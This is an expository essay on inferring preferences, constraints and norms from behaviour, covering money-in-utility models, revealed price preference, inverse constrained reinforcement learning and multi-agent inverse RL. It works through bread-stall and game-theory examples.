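| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 9 | 8.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 11.52 | 9.98 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 10 |

A modeller who estimated $U(x,m)$ before the change and treated it as the household's taste would predict the behaviour in the last column. The old function has $k = 1$ built in, so the household appears to want 4 in cash however cheap paying becomes. Holding no cash even appears infinitely bad, because $\ln m$ falls without limit as $m$ approaches zero. A financial adviser who used this function would keep 4 in cash for a household that no longer needed any, and the household would consume 10 instead of 12.

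A modeller who had the formula for $U$ and its derivation could correct the mistake by substituting the new $k$. As $k$ goes to zero, the two money terms cancel, leaving only $\ln x$. The apparent taste for money came from the payment technology, just as the willing worker's apparent liking for tokens came from the bakery.

A household under a cash-in-advance constraint would also consume 8 at the start, but it would have to hold 8 in cash, giving up 4 in interest. This model has no $k$, so better technology changes nothing until the modeller decides the constraint no longer applies. Cash holdings then fall from 8 to 0 at once. The constraint is easy to find and remove, but it can't describe a gradual change.

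Lucas and Stokey's version allows the range of goods that require cash to shrink gradually. It can also make a household appear to value money itself. If the household spends all its cash on cash goods and buys the rest on credit, its utility $u(c_1, c_2)$ over the two kinds of goods becomes $u(m, x-m)$, where $m is its cash and $x$ is its total spending. A household that likes street food from cash-only stalls would then appear to like cash, but this apparent preference would disappear once the stalls accepted cards.

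### What counts as money

Neil Wallace has a more basic objection, which applies to constraints as well as tastes. In *A Dictum for Monetary Theory* (1996), he argues that monetary theories should not contain an undefined object labelled "money". He objects on these grounds to models with money in the utility or production function, and to cash-in-advance models. He compares money to "the firm" in the theory of industrial organisation, since each is something the theory should explain rather than take as a basic ingredient.

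Elsewhere Wallace takes up a challenge that John Hicks set in 1935, to face the frictions that lead people to hold assets with low returns. Models that explain such holdings by putting money in the utility function, or by requiring it for purchases, are easy to write but can't address which objects serve as money. In the household example, $m$ was "cash". If people start paying with balances on their phones, neither the utility function nor the constraint indicates whether those balances count towards $m$.

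The transaction-cost model explains more but, judging by his rule, would not fully satisfy Wallace either. It explains why a household would hold an asset that lowers transaction costs, but the function $T(c,m)$ assumes that money lowers them and bonds do not. Whether an asset lowers them depends on what sellers accept, and so on other people's behaviour. Wallace wants models that describe assets by their physical properties and let their role in exchange emerge from people's choices. In his example, traders meet at random and carry assets that differ in whether they pay a real dividend. In *Whither Monetary Economics?* (2001), Wallace also argues that the shortcuts contain "hidden inconsistencies" and recommends models with explicit frictions that make money essential.

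Following this advice would mean modelling every trader's decision about what to accept, which is a great deal of work for someone who wants to infer one household's preferences. Poterba and Rotemberg (1986), in *Money in the Utility Function*, defend treating money as a direct source of utility, partly because it avoids this work. They accept that their approach is controversial, but think explicit transaction-cost models are too restrictive for aggregate data. Baumol and Tobin's models, for example, assume that income, the interest rate and the rate of consumption are constant. When income and interest rates vary unpredictably, the best times to move money in and out of the bank become extremely hard to compute.

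Poterba and Rotemberg also question whether money is so different from other things people own. Many durable goods sit idle most of the time, as money does, and unspent money still provides security. They note that consumer goods provide utility in various ways, and think it "arbitrary at best" to exclude the services of money.

The comparison of money with durable goods works less well when institutions change, because a refrigerator keeps food cold under any law but a banknote is useful only while shops accept it. If the modeller represents the desire for each as a preference, only the preference for the refrigerator is likely to still hold after a currency reform.

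Poterba and Rotemberg fitted their model to American data from 1955 to early 1982. Utility depended on consumption and on a measure of liquidity that combined money (cash and current accounts), savings and time deposits, and short-term government debt. They estimated that liquidity's share in utility was 2–4%. In three of their four sets of estimates, they could reject the hypothesis that the assets provided no utility. In one set of estimates, an extra dollar of money in late 1981 was worth twice as much to households as an extra dollar in savings accounts and four times as much as an extra dollar of government debt.

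The study partly answers Wallace's question about what counts as money, because it estimates from data how much each asset contributes, but only for assets that households already held and under the banking rules of the time. Poterba and Rotemberg also conclude that their results strongly support liquidity as a direct source of utility. The equivalence makes that conclusion hard to accept, because households that held money only to save on transaction costs would have behaved in the same way. The estimates therefore show that money was useful, but not that people wanted it for itself.

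### Disliking what one spends

At the bread stall, the shopper received a reward of 1 for each euro she had left, because the model omitted everything else she might buy. *Revealed Price Preference* (Deb, Kitamura and colleagues, 2018) develops a general theory of letting money stand in for omitted goods. Researchers usually see only part of what people buy, such as their groceries, so the paper gives the consumer a utility function $U(z,-e)$, where $z$ is the basket of observed goods and $e$ is what it costs. She can buy any basket, but she dislikes spending.

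This dislike can stand in for the goods that the model leaves out:

$$U(z,-e) = \max_{y:\; p_y y \,\le\, M-e} G(z,y)$$

Here $y$ is everything else she might buy, $p_y$ its prices, $M$ her total budget, and $G$ her utility from all goods together. The more she spends on groceries, the less she has left for $y$. As long as $p_y$ and $M$ stay the same, we can represent the missing goods as a dislike of spending without losing anything.

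If they change, the dislike changes too. Deb and colleagues warn that it may not be stable after a large windfall or a sharp change in prices elsewhere. This matters for rules as well as prices. Suppose the shopper at the bread stall spends all her remaining money on cheese, and the price of cheese doubles. A euro is now worth 0.5 to her instead of 1.

| Shopper | Takes bread before | Takes bread after cheese doubles in price |
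|---|---|---|
| Minds only the fine (a 50% chance of paying 8) | 11.4% | 26.5% |
| Dislikes taking, with no fine | 11.4% | 4.7% |

The fine is in euros, so it hurts the first shopper half as much as before. Paying for bread also hurts her less, but the expected fine was larger than the price, so the appeal of theft increases more than the appeal of buying. For the second shopper, only buying has become more attractive. A modeller who treated "a euro is worth 1" as a fixed taste would expect neither shopper to change, and would miss a chance to find out which one he was observing.

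### Testing the dislike of spending

Deb and colleagues test their model by checking whether a consumer's purchases imply a consistent ranking of prices. In one example, petrol and food both cost 2, and a consumer buys 6 units of petrol and 3 of food. On a later trip, petrol costs 3 and food costs 1, and she buys 5 units of petrol and 4 of food for 19. This second basket would have cost 18 at the earlier prices, leaving her with 1 to spare, so she was better off with those prices.

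These comparisons can contradict each other. Suppose a consumer buys 4 units of the first good when the prices are 2 and 1, and 1 unit of the second good when the prices are 1 and 2. Each basket would have been cheaper at the other prices, so each set of prices seems better than the other. No fixed dislike of spending can explain both purchases. Deb and colleagues prove that if the data contain no such cycles of comparisons, of any length, some utility function of the form $U(z,-e)$ fits them exactly.

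The usual test, based on Afriat's theorem, checks whether each basket a consumer bought was the best available for the amount she spent. It still works when the prices of other goods or her total wealth change, provided that the observed goods form a separate group in her preferences. But it takes the amount spent as given, so it can't show whether one set of prices is better for her than another. The price-preference test can show this, as long as everything outside the model stays the same.

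Deb and colleagues applied their test to households in Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid cash to poor families in randomly chosen villages. They used only households that received no transfers, because the programme could change the prices those households faced without changing their incomes. The goods were rice, kidney beans and sugar, which sellers discounted for larger purchases. They report that, of 2,488 households, 83% passed the price-preference test, 95% passed the usual test and 80% passed both. Prices mostly changed in these households' favour.

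They also used national surveys of household spending in Canada and the United Kingdom to test a version of the model that lets preferences differ across the population, and found support for it. They could usually estimate the share of households that a price change made better or worse off to within ten percentage points.

These results suggest that a stable dislike of spending describes grocery shopping reasonably well over the periods studied. A household that appears only a few times has few opportunities to contradict itself, so a pass is weaker evidence. The test also can't show why people dislike spending. Deb and colleagues point out that the same function fits consumers who care directly about what they pay. They quote Drazen Prelec and George Loewenstein, who think the cost of a purchase "actually detracts from consumption pleasure". The function also fits people who resent paying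 more than they expected.

The function also absorbs some things that aren't preferences, such as inattention to prices. A shopper who is used to paying 2 for bread, and gives only half her attention to a new price of 3, acts as though it were 2.5. A utility function inferred from her choices would then understate how much she dislikes spending, even though she has only misread the price. If a new law required larger price labels, this apparent preference would change.

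A voucher that is valid only today, and only at this stall, could help to separate the explanations. It has no other use, so someone who dislikes spending only for what else the money could buy should spend it freely. If she still hesitates over an expensive loaf, she may care about the price itself. (This test is a suggestion, not one that Deb and colleagues ran.)

### When a high price attracts buyers

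In all these cases a higher price makes the same purchase less attractive, but economists have also studied buyers for whom a higher price makes it more attractive. Thorstein Veblen argued in 1899 that people buy expensive things to display their wealth. In a 1944 paper, Tibor Scitovsky examined the habit of judging quality by price. Robert Pollak considered such preferences more generally in *Price Dependent Preferences* (1977), where prices enter the utility function directly.

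Some of these buyers would fail the test for a dislike of spending. Suppose someone buys a watch when watches cost 200 and handbags cost 100, and buys a handbag when the prices are reversed. Each item would have been cheaper at the other prices, so her choices form a cycle. But a buyer who chose the same watch every time would pass, even if she bought it only to impress people.

Veblen's and Scitovsky's buyers can look alike in the records, but they belong in different parts of the model. If a shopper takes a high price as a sign of good workmanship, she wants the workmanship, and the modeller should put the price's effect on what she expects to get in her believed dynamics. If she wants to impress her neighbours, the result depends on how they react, which is also part of the dynamics from her point of view. The price itself belongs in her reward only if she would enjoy having paid a lot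 even when nobody knew.

A price cut could help tell them apart. Suppose the shop halves the price of the watch and convinces everyone that the quality is the same. The shopper who cared about quality has more reason to buy. The one who wanted to impress people may lose interest, though she would still welcome a discount that nobody else knew about.

### Prices before tastes

With so many possible explanations, a modeller must decide which to try first. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar among people. They argued that when behaviour differs, economists should keep looking for differences in prices, incomes and other constraints instead of attributing it to taste.

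Suppose one household holds 4 in cash and another holds 3, with the same interest rate and the same total of 12. Stigler and Becker would ask what each household pays to move its savings, rather than assume that the first likes money more. In the example above they would be right, because the fee $k$ is 1 for the first household and 0.5 for the second. Their approach leads the modeller to collect information about fees, which helps to predict what happens when fees change.

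They extended the approach to cases that look like pure taste. In their account, people use goods, time and skill to produce the things they ultimately want. Someone who listens to a lot of music becomes better at appreciating it, so she gets more from an hour of listening than a beginner does, even though her wants haven't changed.

In an IRL model, their advice amounts to a strong prior that people's rewards are similar and a weak prior about the dynamics they face. At the bread stall, the two priors tried earlier led to predictions of theft on 50% and 81% of visits if enforcement ended. If the modeller keeps the looser prior about the chance of being caught but cuts the standard deviation for the dislike of stealing from 1 to 0.2, he attributes nearly all the shopper's honesty to fear of the fine, and the prediction rises to 87%.

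Critics of Stigler and Becker can object that their rule is too easy to follow, because a modeller can always attribute a difference in behaviour to an unmeasured cost or an unseen skill. For example, a modeller could say that a shopper who never steals might lack the skill to enjoy stolen bread. Moving the difference out of the reward adds nothing unless someone can measure the cost or skill separately. New York's diplomats are a harder case for the rule, since they parked so differently while the city enforced fines against none of them. A follower of Stigler and Becker might look for penalties that some governments imposed at home. If there were no such penalties, a difference in attitudes would be the better explanation.

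Albert Hirschman objected in *Against Parsimony* (1984) that the approach treats all preferences like a taste for apples over pears. People also have values, which they argue about and sometimes change. He thought economists overlooked this when they recommended charging firms for pollution instead of prohibiting it. A charge raises the cost of polluting, but a ban also marks it as wrong, and may change what people think of it. If Hirschman is right, a new law against theft could both expose the shopper to a fine and strengthen her dislike of stealing. A modeller who assumed her reward stayed the same would then underestimate her honesty once the law was in force, and overestimate how much she would steal if the town later stopped enforcing it.

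## Treating rules as constraints or norms

A modeller can write a ban on pollution as a constraint, which removes an action, whereas a charge would make it less attractive. The modeller then keeps the reward for outcomes fixed, such as 5 for bread and 1 for each euro, and infers which actions people treat as off limits.

### The constrained decision process

A constrained Markov decision process adds two things to the ordinary one, a cost function $c(s,a)$ and a budget $\epsilon$. "Cost" here means neither euros nor displeasure. It measures violations, so at the bread stall it could be 1 for taking the baker's loaf and 0 for everything else. The agent then solves

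$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \beta^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \beta^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \epsilon$$

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes hard constraints from soft ones. A constraint is hard when the cost budget is zero and no costs are negative, so the agent must never do anything that has a cost. With a larger budget the constraint is soft, and the agent may sometimes break the rule if its average cost stays within the budget.

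Algorithms usually solve this problem by turning the constraint into a penalty. They replace the reward with $r - \lambda c$ and adjust $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, until the agent only just stays within the budget. Within one environment, a soft constraint therefore produces the same behaviour as a dislike of size $\lambda$. If the shopper at the stall allows herself to take bread on at most 11.4% of visits, and nobody enforces the rule, $\lambda$ is 4 and she behaves like the shopper with a dislike of 4.

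In this constructed example (softmax choice, $\sigma = 1$, no enforcement), the two models make different predictions when the price of bread rises from 2 to 7.

| Model | Takes bread at a price of 2 | Takes bread at a price of 7 | Goes without at a price of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of 4 | 11.4% | 70.5% | 25.9% |
| Soft constraint, at most 11.4% | 11.4% | 11.4% | 78.0% |
| Hard constraint | 0% | 0% | 88.1% |

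At the higher price, buying is worth −2. Taking is still worth 1 to the shopper with a fixed dislike, so it becomes her best option. A shopper under the hard constraint never takes bread and usually goes without. The soft constraint keeps theft at 11.4%, but the multiplier $\lambda$ has to rise from 4 to 6.9. Because $\lambda$ depends on how tempting theft is, a modeller who measures it at one price can't assume it will hold at another.

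At the old price of 2, a shopper under a hard constraint never steals, while an imperfect optimiser who only dislikes theft sometimes does. If shoppers optimise perfectly, a ban and any dislike above 2 both lead them to buy every time at that price. At a price of 7, a perfect optimiser steals every time if her dislike is between 2 and 5, and goes without if it is above 5 or if she treats theft as forbidden.

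Unlike the fixed dislike, the soft constraint also fits Paul F.'s bagel customers, who paid at the same rate after he raised his prices. Under the soft constraint, raising the price of bread from 2 to 3 lowers the share of eaten loaves the shopper pays for only from 88% to 87%. But Paul F.'s own explanation, that some customers are honest and others cheat, seems more natural than one in which a person keeps to a quota of thefts.

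### Inferring what people treat as forbidden

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) infers the constraint from behaviour. Liu and colleagues explain that most of these methods take the reward as known, because many combinations of reward and constraint fit the same behaviour. In the stall example, the modeller would first need to know how much the shopper values bread and euros.

Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry introduced the main approach in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, meaning a complete sequence of states and actions, and let $D$ be the recorded trajectories. In a deterministic world, the probability of the records under a set of prohibitions $C$ is

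$$p(D\,|\,C) = \prod_{\tau \in D} \frac{e^{r(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}[\tau \text{ obeys } C]}{Z_C}, \qquad Z_C = \sum_{\tau \text{ obeys } C} e^{r(\tau)}$$

This is the softmax rule applied to whole trajectories. If everyone in the records obeyed $C$, the numerator doesn't depend on $C$, so the records become more probable as $Z_C$ shrinks. The best-fitting prohibitions therefore remove highly rewarding trajectories that nobody took.

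Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds prohibitions one at a time. Suppose a shopper buys bread on all 20 visits, and the modeller assumes that there are no fines and that the shopper doesn't dislike stealing.

1. With nothing forbidden, $Z_C = e^5 + e^3 + e^0 = 169.5$. The model expects her to take bread on most visits and to buy on only about 12%.
2. The algorithm tries forbidding each action that never occurs in the records. Forbidding theft cuts $Z_C$ to 21.1 and makes each purchase 8 times as probable. Forbidding her to leave empty-handed makes each purchase less than 1% more probable.
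3. It adds the prohibition that helps most, which is the one on theft.
4. It tries again. Forbidding her to leave would now make each purchase 5% more probable. The algorithm stops when the improvement is too small to justify a longer list.

The algorithm needs the stopping rule because it would always fit the data best by forbidding every action that nobody took. Without the rule, a shopper who had never bought rye bread would appear to be forbidden from buying it.

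The result depends heavily on the assumed dynamics. If the modeller includes an expected fine of 4, taking is worth only 1, and a ban on theft makes each purchase just 13% more probable. Over 20 visits, the ban then makes the records 11 times as probable, compared with about $10^{18}$ times when the modeller left the fine out. An omitted fine can therefore end up in the constraint, just as it can end up in the reward. The method also can't cope with a single recorded theft, because a ban on theft gives that record a probability of zero. (The stall calculations are illustrations, not results from the paper.)

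Later methods relax some of these limits. An algorithm can't list every state and action in a continuous environment, so *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Malik et al., 2020) trains a neural network to estimate how likely each action is to be permitted. The algorithm alternates between finding the best policy under the current estimates and updating the estimates, raising them for actions the expert took and lowering them for actions the policy took. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim et al., 2023) uses demonstrations of several tasks to avoid prohibiting too much. Someone who avoids rye when buying breakfast may buy it for a party, but she will pay in both cases, which suggests that paying is a rule and avoiding rye is not.

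*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for inferring a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one, with a confidence level the user chooses, such as 90%. When there are few demonstrations, the inferred constraint is very strict and the resulting policy gets little reward. The method then reports that more data is needed. This caution suits a car changing lanes, but in a market it could prohibit a lot of harmless trade, such as buying from a stall that nobody in the records had visited.

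Researchers have developed these methods mainly for physical tasks, so applying them to market rules is an extrapolation. Liu and colleagues highlight driving, robot control and sports analytics, and *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) learns a collision-avoidance constraint for a quadcopter.

### Constraints and penalties in new environments

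ICRL is hard to run because it has to find a cost function, a multiplier $\lambda$ and a policy together. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) shows that the modeller can often leave out the multiplier. If every non-negative multiple of an allowed cost function is also allowed, the learned cost can absorb $\lambda$, and the problem without the multiplier has the same optimal value as the original. Under some further conditions, ordinary IRL solves this simpler problem.

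They tested this on five simulated bodies, including a walker, a swimmer and an inverted pendulum, which mostly had to stay out of part of the space. They measured the reward earned before the first violation and the share of episodes with any violation. Plain IRL earned about as much reward as an established ICRL method and generally had fewer violations. With three technical improvements, it was significantly better on reward and on most measures of violations. Hugessen and colleagues caution that results varied a lot between runs and that the two methods used different learning algorithms, so they don't conclude that IRL is always better.

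These experiments used the same environments for learning and testing. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the approaches in environments not used for learning. One algorithm learned a constraint, and the other learned a correction to the known reward. In theory, the correction takes less data to learn. With a discount factor of 0.9 and other things equal, the bound on the data needed is 100 times lower for the correction.

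A correction that makes an agent follow a rule in one environment can fail in another. In a small example from Yue and colleagues, an agent crosses a grid to a goal worth 10, and the direct route passes through a forbidden cell. With a correction of −3 for that cell, the direct route is worth 1.9 at the decisive step and the detour 2.4, so the agent takes the detour. They then double the value of the goal and make movement unreliable in some cells. With the same correction, the direct route is worth 6.8 and the detour 4.0, so the agent goes through the forbidden cell.

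They also ran both algorithms on four larger grids. The goal was worth 1 in the original versions and 2, 7, 7 or 15 in the new ones, and the share of the agent's moves that were random rose from 5% to 10%. The corrections were faster to learn in the original grids but led to violations in the new ones. The learned constraints kept the agent out of the forbidden cells, and its reward approached the expert's. The change in goal value was a hard test for a penalty of fixed size, because the goal became up to 15 times as valuable.

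Hugessen and colleagues nevertheless argue that learning by IRL loses nothing when the task changes. Most of the disagreement arises because the two groups transfer different things. Yue and colleagues transfer the penalty at its old size, as if the shopper's dislike stayed at 4. Hugessen and colleagues propose transferring the learned function as a constraint and calculating a new multiplier, which at the stall would rise to 6.9 for the soft constraint. To calculate it, the modeller has to know the budget, which an unconstrained reward doesn't contain.

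Yue and colleagues' guarantee covers only hard constraints on actions forbidden in both the old and new environments. They accept that changes in the dynamics can offset a soft constraint, though such a constraint is still less affected by changes in the reward than a correction is. In the stall example, the guarantee would apply if the price of bread changed but the property rule didn't. If the town abolished the rule, the constraint would still prevent something that is now permitted.

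Storing the rule separately makes it easy to delete, but deleting it restores the full value of 5 for taking the item. At a price of 2, the model then predicts theft on 87.6% of visits, the same rate as for a shopper who fears only the fine. A shopper who avoids theft because the law forbids it might behave that way, but one who thinks theft is wrong would not. The constraint fits both shoppers because it records what they won't do without recording their reasons.

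### Rules with parts, and rules that people share

A list of forbidden actions leaves out much of what a property rule contains. In *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom divide institutional statements into up to five parts. The table shows these parts for a property rule about bread, and the last column is an inference about where each part would go in a decision process.

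| Part | In the bread rule | Place in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes (who it covers) | Customers | States |
| Deontic (must, may or must not) | must not | Constraint or reward |
| Aim (the action) | take bread | Actions |
| Conditions (when it applies) | without paying, | States |
| Or else (the sanction) | or else pay a fine of 8. | Dynamics |

Crawford and Ostrom call a statement with all five parts a rule. A statement without the sanction is a norm, and one without the sanction or the "must not" is a shared strategy, such as "customers pay for bread". All three can produce the same purchases. Crawford and Ostrom represent the force of "must not" by adding terms to people's payoffs for things like guilt, pride and others' disapproval. This is closer to treating the institution as reward than as a hard constraint.

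Some institutions also give people new options. Contract law lets two people bind themselves to a future sale, and money lets a baker sell bread to someone who has no goods he wants. A constraint can only remove actions, so a modeller has to write these parts of an institution into the states and dynamics.

Constraint inference might handle one kind of norm better than ordinary IRL does. Where an IRL system might dismiss the Awá's surplus arrows as useless, an ICRL system that knew how much effort the arrows cost would notice that nobody travels light, and would infer that travelling light is forbidden. It would struggle with rules that cost people almost nothing, such as which side of the stall to queue on, because forbidding an unattractive alternative barely makes the records more probable. An algorithm that looks for the shortest list of prohibitions would therefore tend to leave out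 the cheap "silly rules" that can help a group stay together. (This is an inference from how the two models work.)

The methods so far look for limits on individual behaviour, but people in the same town usually follow the same rules. Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan use this regularity in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (2024). Each simulated agent assumes that most of the others follow a common set of norms while pursuing their own desires. The agent starts with candidate obligations and prohibitions, observes who complies, and updates its belief in each candidate. A newcomer can learn an existing group's norms this way. Agents who start with different beliefs can also converge on shared norms, including norms for managing resources and for compensating those who do work that benefits everyone.

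Suppose a modeller gives a 10% chance to a shared rule that makes everyone pay. If there is no such rule, each shopper has an independent 50% chance of disliking theft enough to pay. The modeller should raise the probability of a shared rule to 18% after seeing one shopper pay, 78% after five different shoppers, and 99% after ten. This is why observing many people can help more than observing one person many times. Agreement among people with different wants suggests a common cause, but that cause could be a norm or enforcement, since all ten shoppers face the same police and a shared fear of fines would produce the same pattern.

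### Whether preferences can contain norms

Some alignment researchers think that norms should not be modelled as preferences at all. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise what they call the preferentist approach, which treats human behaviour as approximately maximising a reward or utility function, and AI alignment as satisfying people's preferences. They include IRL among the methods that make these assumptions.

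They object to the description of people because they think preferences aren't basic, but are constructed from reasons and values that people may be unable to rank on a single scale. They object to the goal because they think an AI system should follow normative standards suited to its social role, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. The difference matters for a shopper who doesn't mind stealing. A shopping assistant that matched her preferences would take bread whenever it could avoid a fine, while one that followed the standards of its role would pay.

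*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) defines norms as shared rules or expectations that guide behaviour. It argues that preferences inferred from choices mix values with impulse, addiction and social pressure. Preferences also don't show why someone made a choice. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, a preference model represents this as a difference in taste and leaves out the reasons each group could offer the other.

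At the stall, the reasons for a rule help settle cases that the records don't cover. Suppose the baker puts yesterday's loaves outside with a sign saying "free". Someone who avoids theft because the bread belongs to the baker can take one. An agent whose learned reward only penalises leaving without paying would not take one, and neither would an agent that had learned the same rule as a constraint. Separating the rule from the reward therefore doesn't provide the reasons for the rule.

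In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read and scored 94 papers on value alignment and found that most don't define values and instead use preferences as a stand-in. They selected the papers from those that cite four well-known works, mostly on learning from human preferences or feedback, so the sample probably overstates how much the wider field depends on preferences.

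A defender of rewards can reply that a rich enough reward could contain all of this. If the state includes who owns the bread, whether the owner has given permission, what the customer has promised and what the law says, the reward can depend on any of these. Even a hard ban can be expressed as a penalty larger than any possible gain. If other rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, a penalty above 20 is enough to stop an optimiser from ever stealing, as long as she always has a permitted action.

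The reply is right about what a reward can represent. Edelman and colleagues partly anticipate it by saying that utility functions have no place for reasons "without impractically large state spaces". Learning such a reward is harder. If an optimiser always pays at a price of 2, her dislike of stealing could be 3 or 20, so a modeller who enters 20 is assuming that the optimiser wouldn't steal at any price. A modeller who uses a hard constraint makes the same assumption.

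Treating a rule as a hard constraint can also be too strong. At a self-service till, a careful customer might forget to scan a loaf once in a thousand visits. A hard constraint against leaving with unpaid bread would forbid her to use the till, because it allows no chance of a violation. A large penalty could keep her away too, while a moderate one would lead her to check her basket. A ban without exceptions would also forbid a starving person to take a loaf, which many people would excuse. A shopper pays at ordinary prices whether she follows a ban or weighs a penalty, so distinguishing the two would require observing her when bread is expensive or she is very hungry.

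## Prices set by many people at once

The bread stall charged 2 because the example set the price there. Real prices come from what everybody buys and sells, so a modeller who puts a market in the dynamics is putting other people's choices there. There are three common ways to do it:

- Fit a price process to past data. The price is part of the state and moves in the same way whatever any one person does, so each person is a price-taker.
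- Write down the trading rules and model the other traders, each with a reward of their own. Prices then come out of what they all do.
- Treat the whole market as one agent and infer a reward for it.

All three can reproduce the same history of prices. They part ways when many people change what they do at the same time.

### What a fixed price leaves out

In a hypothetical town, 100 households each want at most one loaf of bread a day. The most each would pay for it varies across households, spread evenly from 0 to 10, so at a price of $p$ they buy $100 - 10p$ loaves. The bakers supply $10p$ loaves, because a higher price makes it worth lighting more ovens. Supply equals demand at a price of 5, and 50 loaves are sold each day.

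A modeller who fits a price process to this town observes a price of 5 every day and treats it as fixed. This works for a single household, because if one that now goes without bread decided to buy a loaf at any price, the price would rise only to 5.05. But the model assumes the same fixed price for every household, so it implies that all 100 could buy bread at 5, when the bakers supply 100 loaves only at a price of 10. If the town used this model to budget for buying every household a loaf, it would set aside 500 and need 1,000.

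A smaller scheme runs into the same trouble. Suppose the town pays households 2 for each loaf they buy.

| | Price fixed at 5 | Price set by supply and demand |
|---|---|---|
| Bakers receive | 5 | 6 |
| Households pay | 3 | 4 |
| Loaves sold | 70 | 60 |
| Cost to the town | 140 | 120 |

In the fixed-price model, households receive the whole subsidy, when half of it actually goes to the bakers. Both columns use the same household preferences, so a better estimate of what people want would not correct the mistake. Adding seasons and random shocks to the price process would not correct it either, as long as households' purchases still don't affect prices. Lucas's warning applies to a fitted price process because it may not hold after a policy change.

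### Inferring several people's rewards

To make the price respond, the modeller has to include the other traders. The usual framework is a Markov game, a decision process with several players. Each player has their own actions and reward, and the next state depends on all the players' actions. A player's regret is the most they could gain by changing their own policy while the others kept theirs. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which every player's regret is zero.

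In 2011, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell posed the inverse equilibrium problem, which is to find payoffs that would make the observed behaviour of a group of players an equilibrium. They worked with one-round games and allowed the players to coordinate on a shared signal, such as who reached a piece of land first.

Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the problem into one ordinary IRL problem for each player. They hold everyone else's policy at what the data show, so that each player faces a single-agent decision process. The others' behaviour enters player $i$'s dynamics just as the baker's and the magistrate's entered the shopper's. It also gets averaged into the player's reward:

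$$r_i(s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i}|s)\,R_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})$$

Here $a_{-i}$ is what the others do, $\pi_{-i}$ is their policy, and $R_i$ is the player's reward for each combination of actions. Economists who study competition between firms use the same approach. Aguirregabiria and colleagues explain that, once the rivals' strategies are given, a firm solves a single-agent problem whose profits and transitions both depend on those strategies.

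Fu and colleagues prove that the observed behaviour is close to an equilibrium under the rewards learned in this way. The method saves a lot of computation because it never solves the whole game. They tested it on a simulated chase in which one player tries to reach a landmark and the other blocks the way. The greatest regret of either player was 0.067 with the learned rewards, 0.011 for the expert players and 41.3 for random play. But the player heading for the landmark scored −6.50 on average, against −3.84 for the expert. Players can have low regret and still play differently from the experts, because low regret shows only that neither player could gain much by changing strategy alone.

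### Why one equilibrium fits many rewards

Fu and colleagues show what can go wrong in the game of Chicken, where two drivers approach a crossing. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the one going straight gains 1 and the one swerving loses 1. If both go straight, they crash and lose 10 each. Fu and colleagues recorded the first driver swerving and the second going straight, then learned a reward for each that did not depend on what the other did. The first driver's reward was 0.255 for swerving and −0.245 for going straight. The second's was −0.233 for swerving and 0.267 for going straight.

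These rewards fit the recorded behaviour perfectly, but they make the first driver appear to enjoy giving way. The real driver would go straight against someone who swerved, while a driver with the learned reward would still swerve. Two drivers with the second driver's learned reward would both go straight and crash.

The same thing could happen on a street with enough Sunday trade for one baker. One opens and the other stays closed, and the method would conclude that the second baker likes her Sundays off. If her rival retired, it would predict that she stayed closed, although his being open was her only reason. (The bakers are a constructed example.)

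Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the full set of rewards that fit an observed equilibrium. One of their examples is the stag hunt, in which two hunters do best if both hunt stag but can each settle for a hare. If both always hunt stag, the data show only that neither would rather hunt hare while the other hunts stag. Each hunter's payoffs when the other hunts hare could be anything. Some of the rewards that fit make stag the best choice whatever the other hunter does, and others make it an equilibrium for the two to hunt different animals.

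Money has the same structure, though this is an inference and not an example from the paper. If every trader accepts tokens, a modeller can infer from the records that nobody would rather refuse them while everyone else accepts, but not what a trader would do if the others began to refuse. The modeller would need to know that to predict a run on the currency.

Freihaut and Ramponi's remedy is the softmax rule, under which players sometimes choose the less attractive action and so reveal more about their payoffs. In their example, two hunters get 3 each if both hunt stag, 1 each if both hunt hare and 0 otherwise. Their choices are noisy to different degrees, so one hunts stag 78% of the time and the other 89%. A modeller who knows the noise levels and assumes that the hunters have the same payoffs can work out that hunting stag is worth 3 more than hunting hare if the other hunts stag, and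 about 1 less if he hunts hare. Both differences are correct, though the four payoffs themselves remain unknown. Without the assumption of shared payoffs, each hunter's behaviour gives only one equation for his two unknown differences. That assumption is a strong one for a market, where buyers and sellers want different things.

In general, a player's reward in a game has an entry for every combination of the players' actions, while a policy covers only the player's own actions. Behaviour therefore reveals only the average $r_i$ over whatever the others were doing at the time. If the others act differently, the average changes too, by an amount that can't be worked out from the data.

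Freihaut and Ramponi find a case in which behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. This requires that one player's gain is the other's loss, and that the reward is the sum of a part that depends on one player's action and a part that depends on the other's. Trade meets neither condition, because a sale normally leaves both sides better off and what a buyer gains from an offer depends on whether the seller accepts it.

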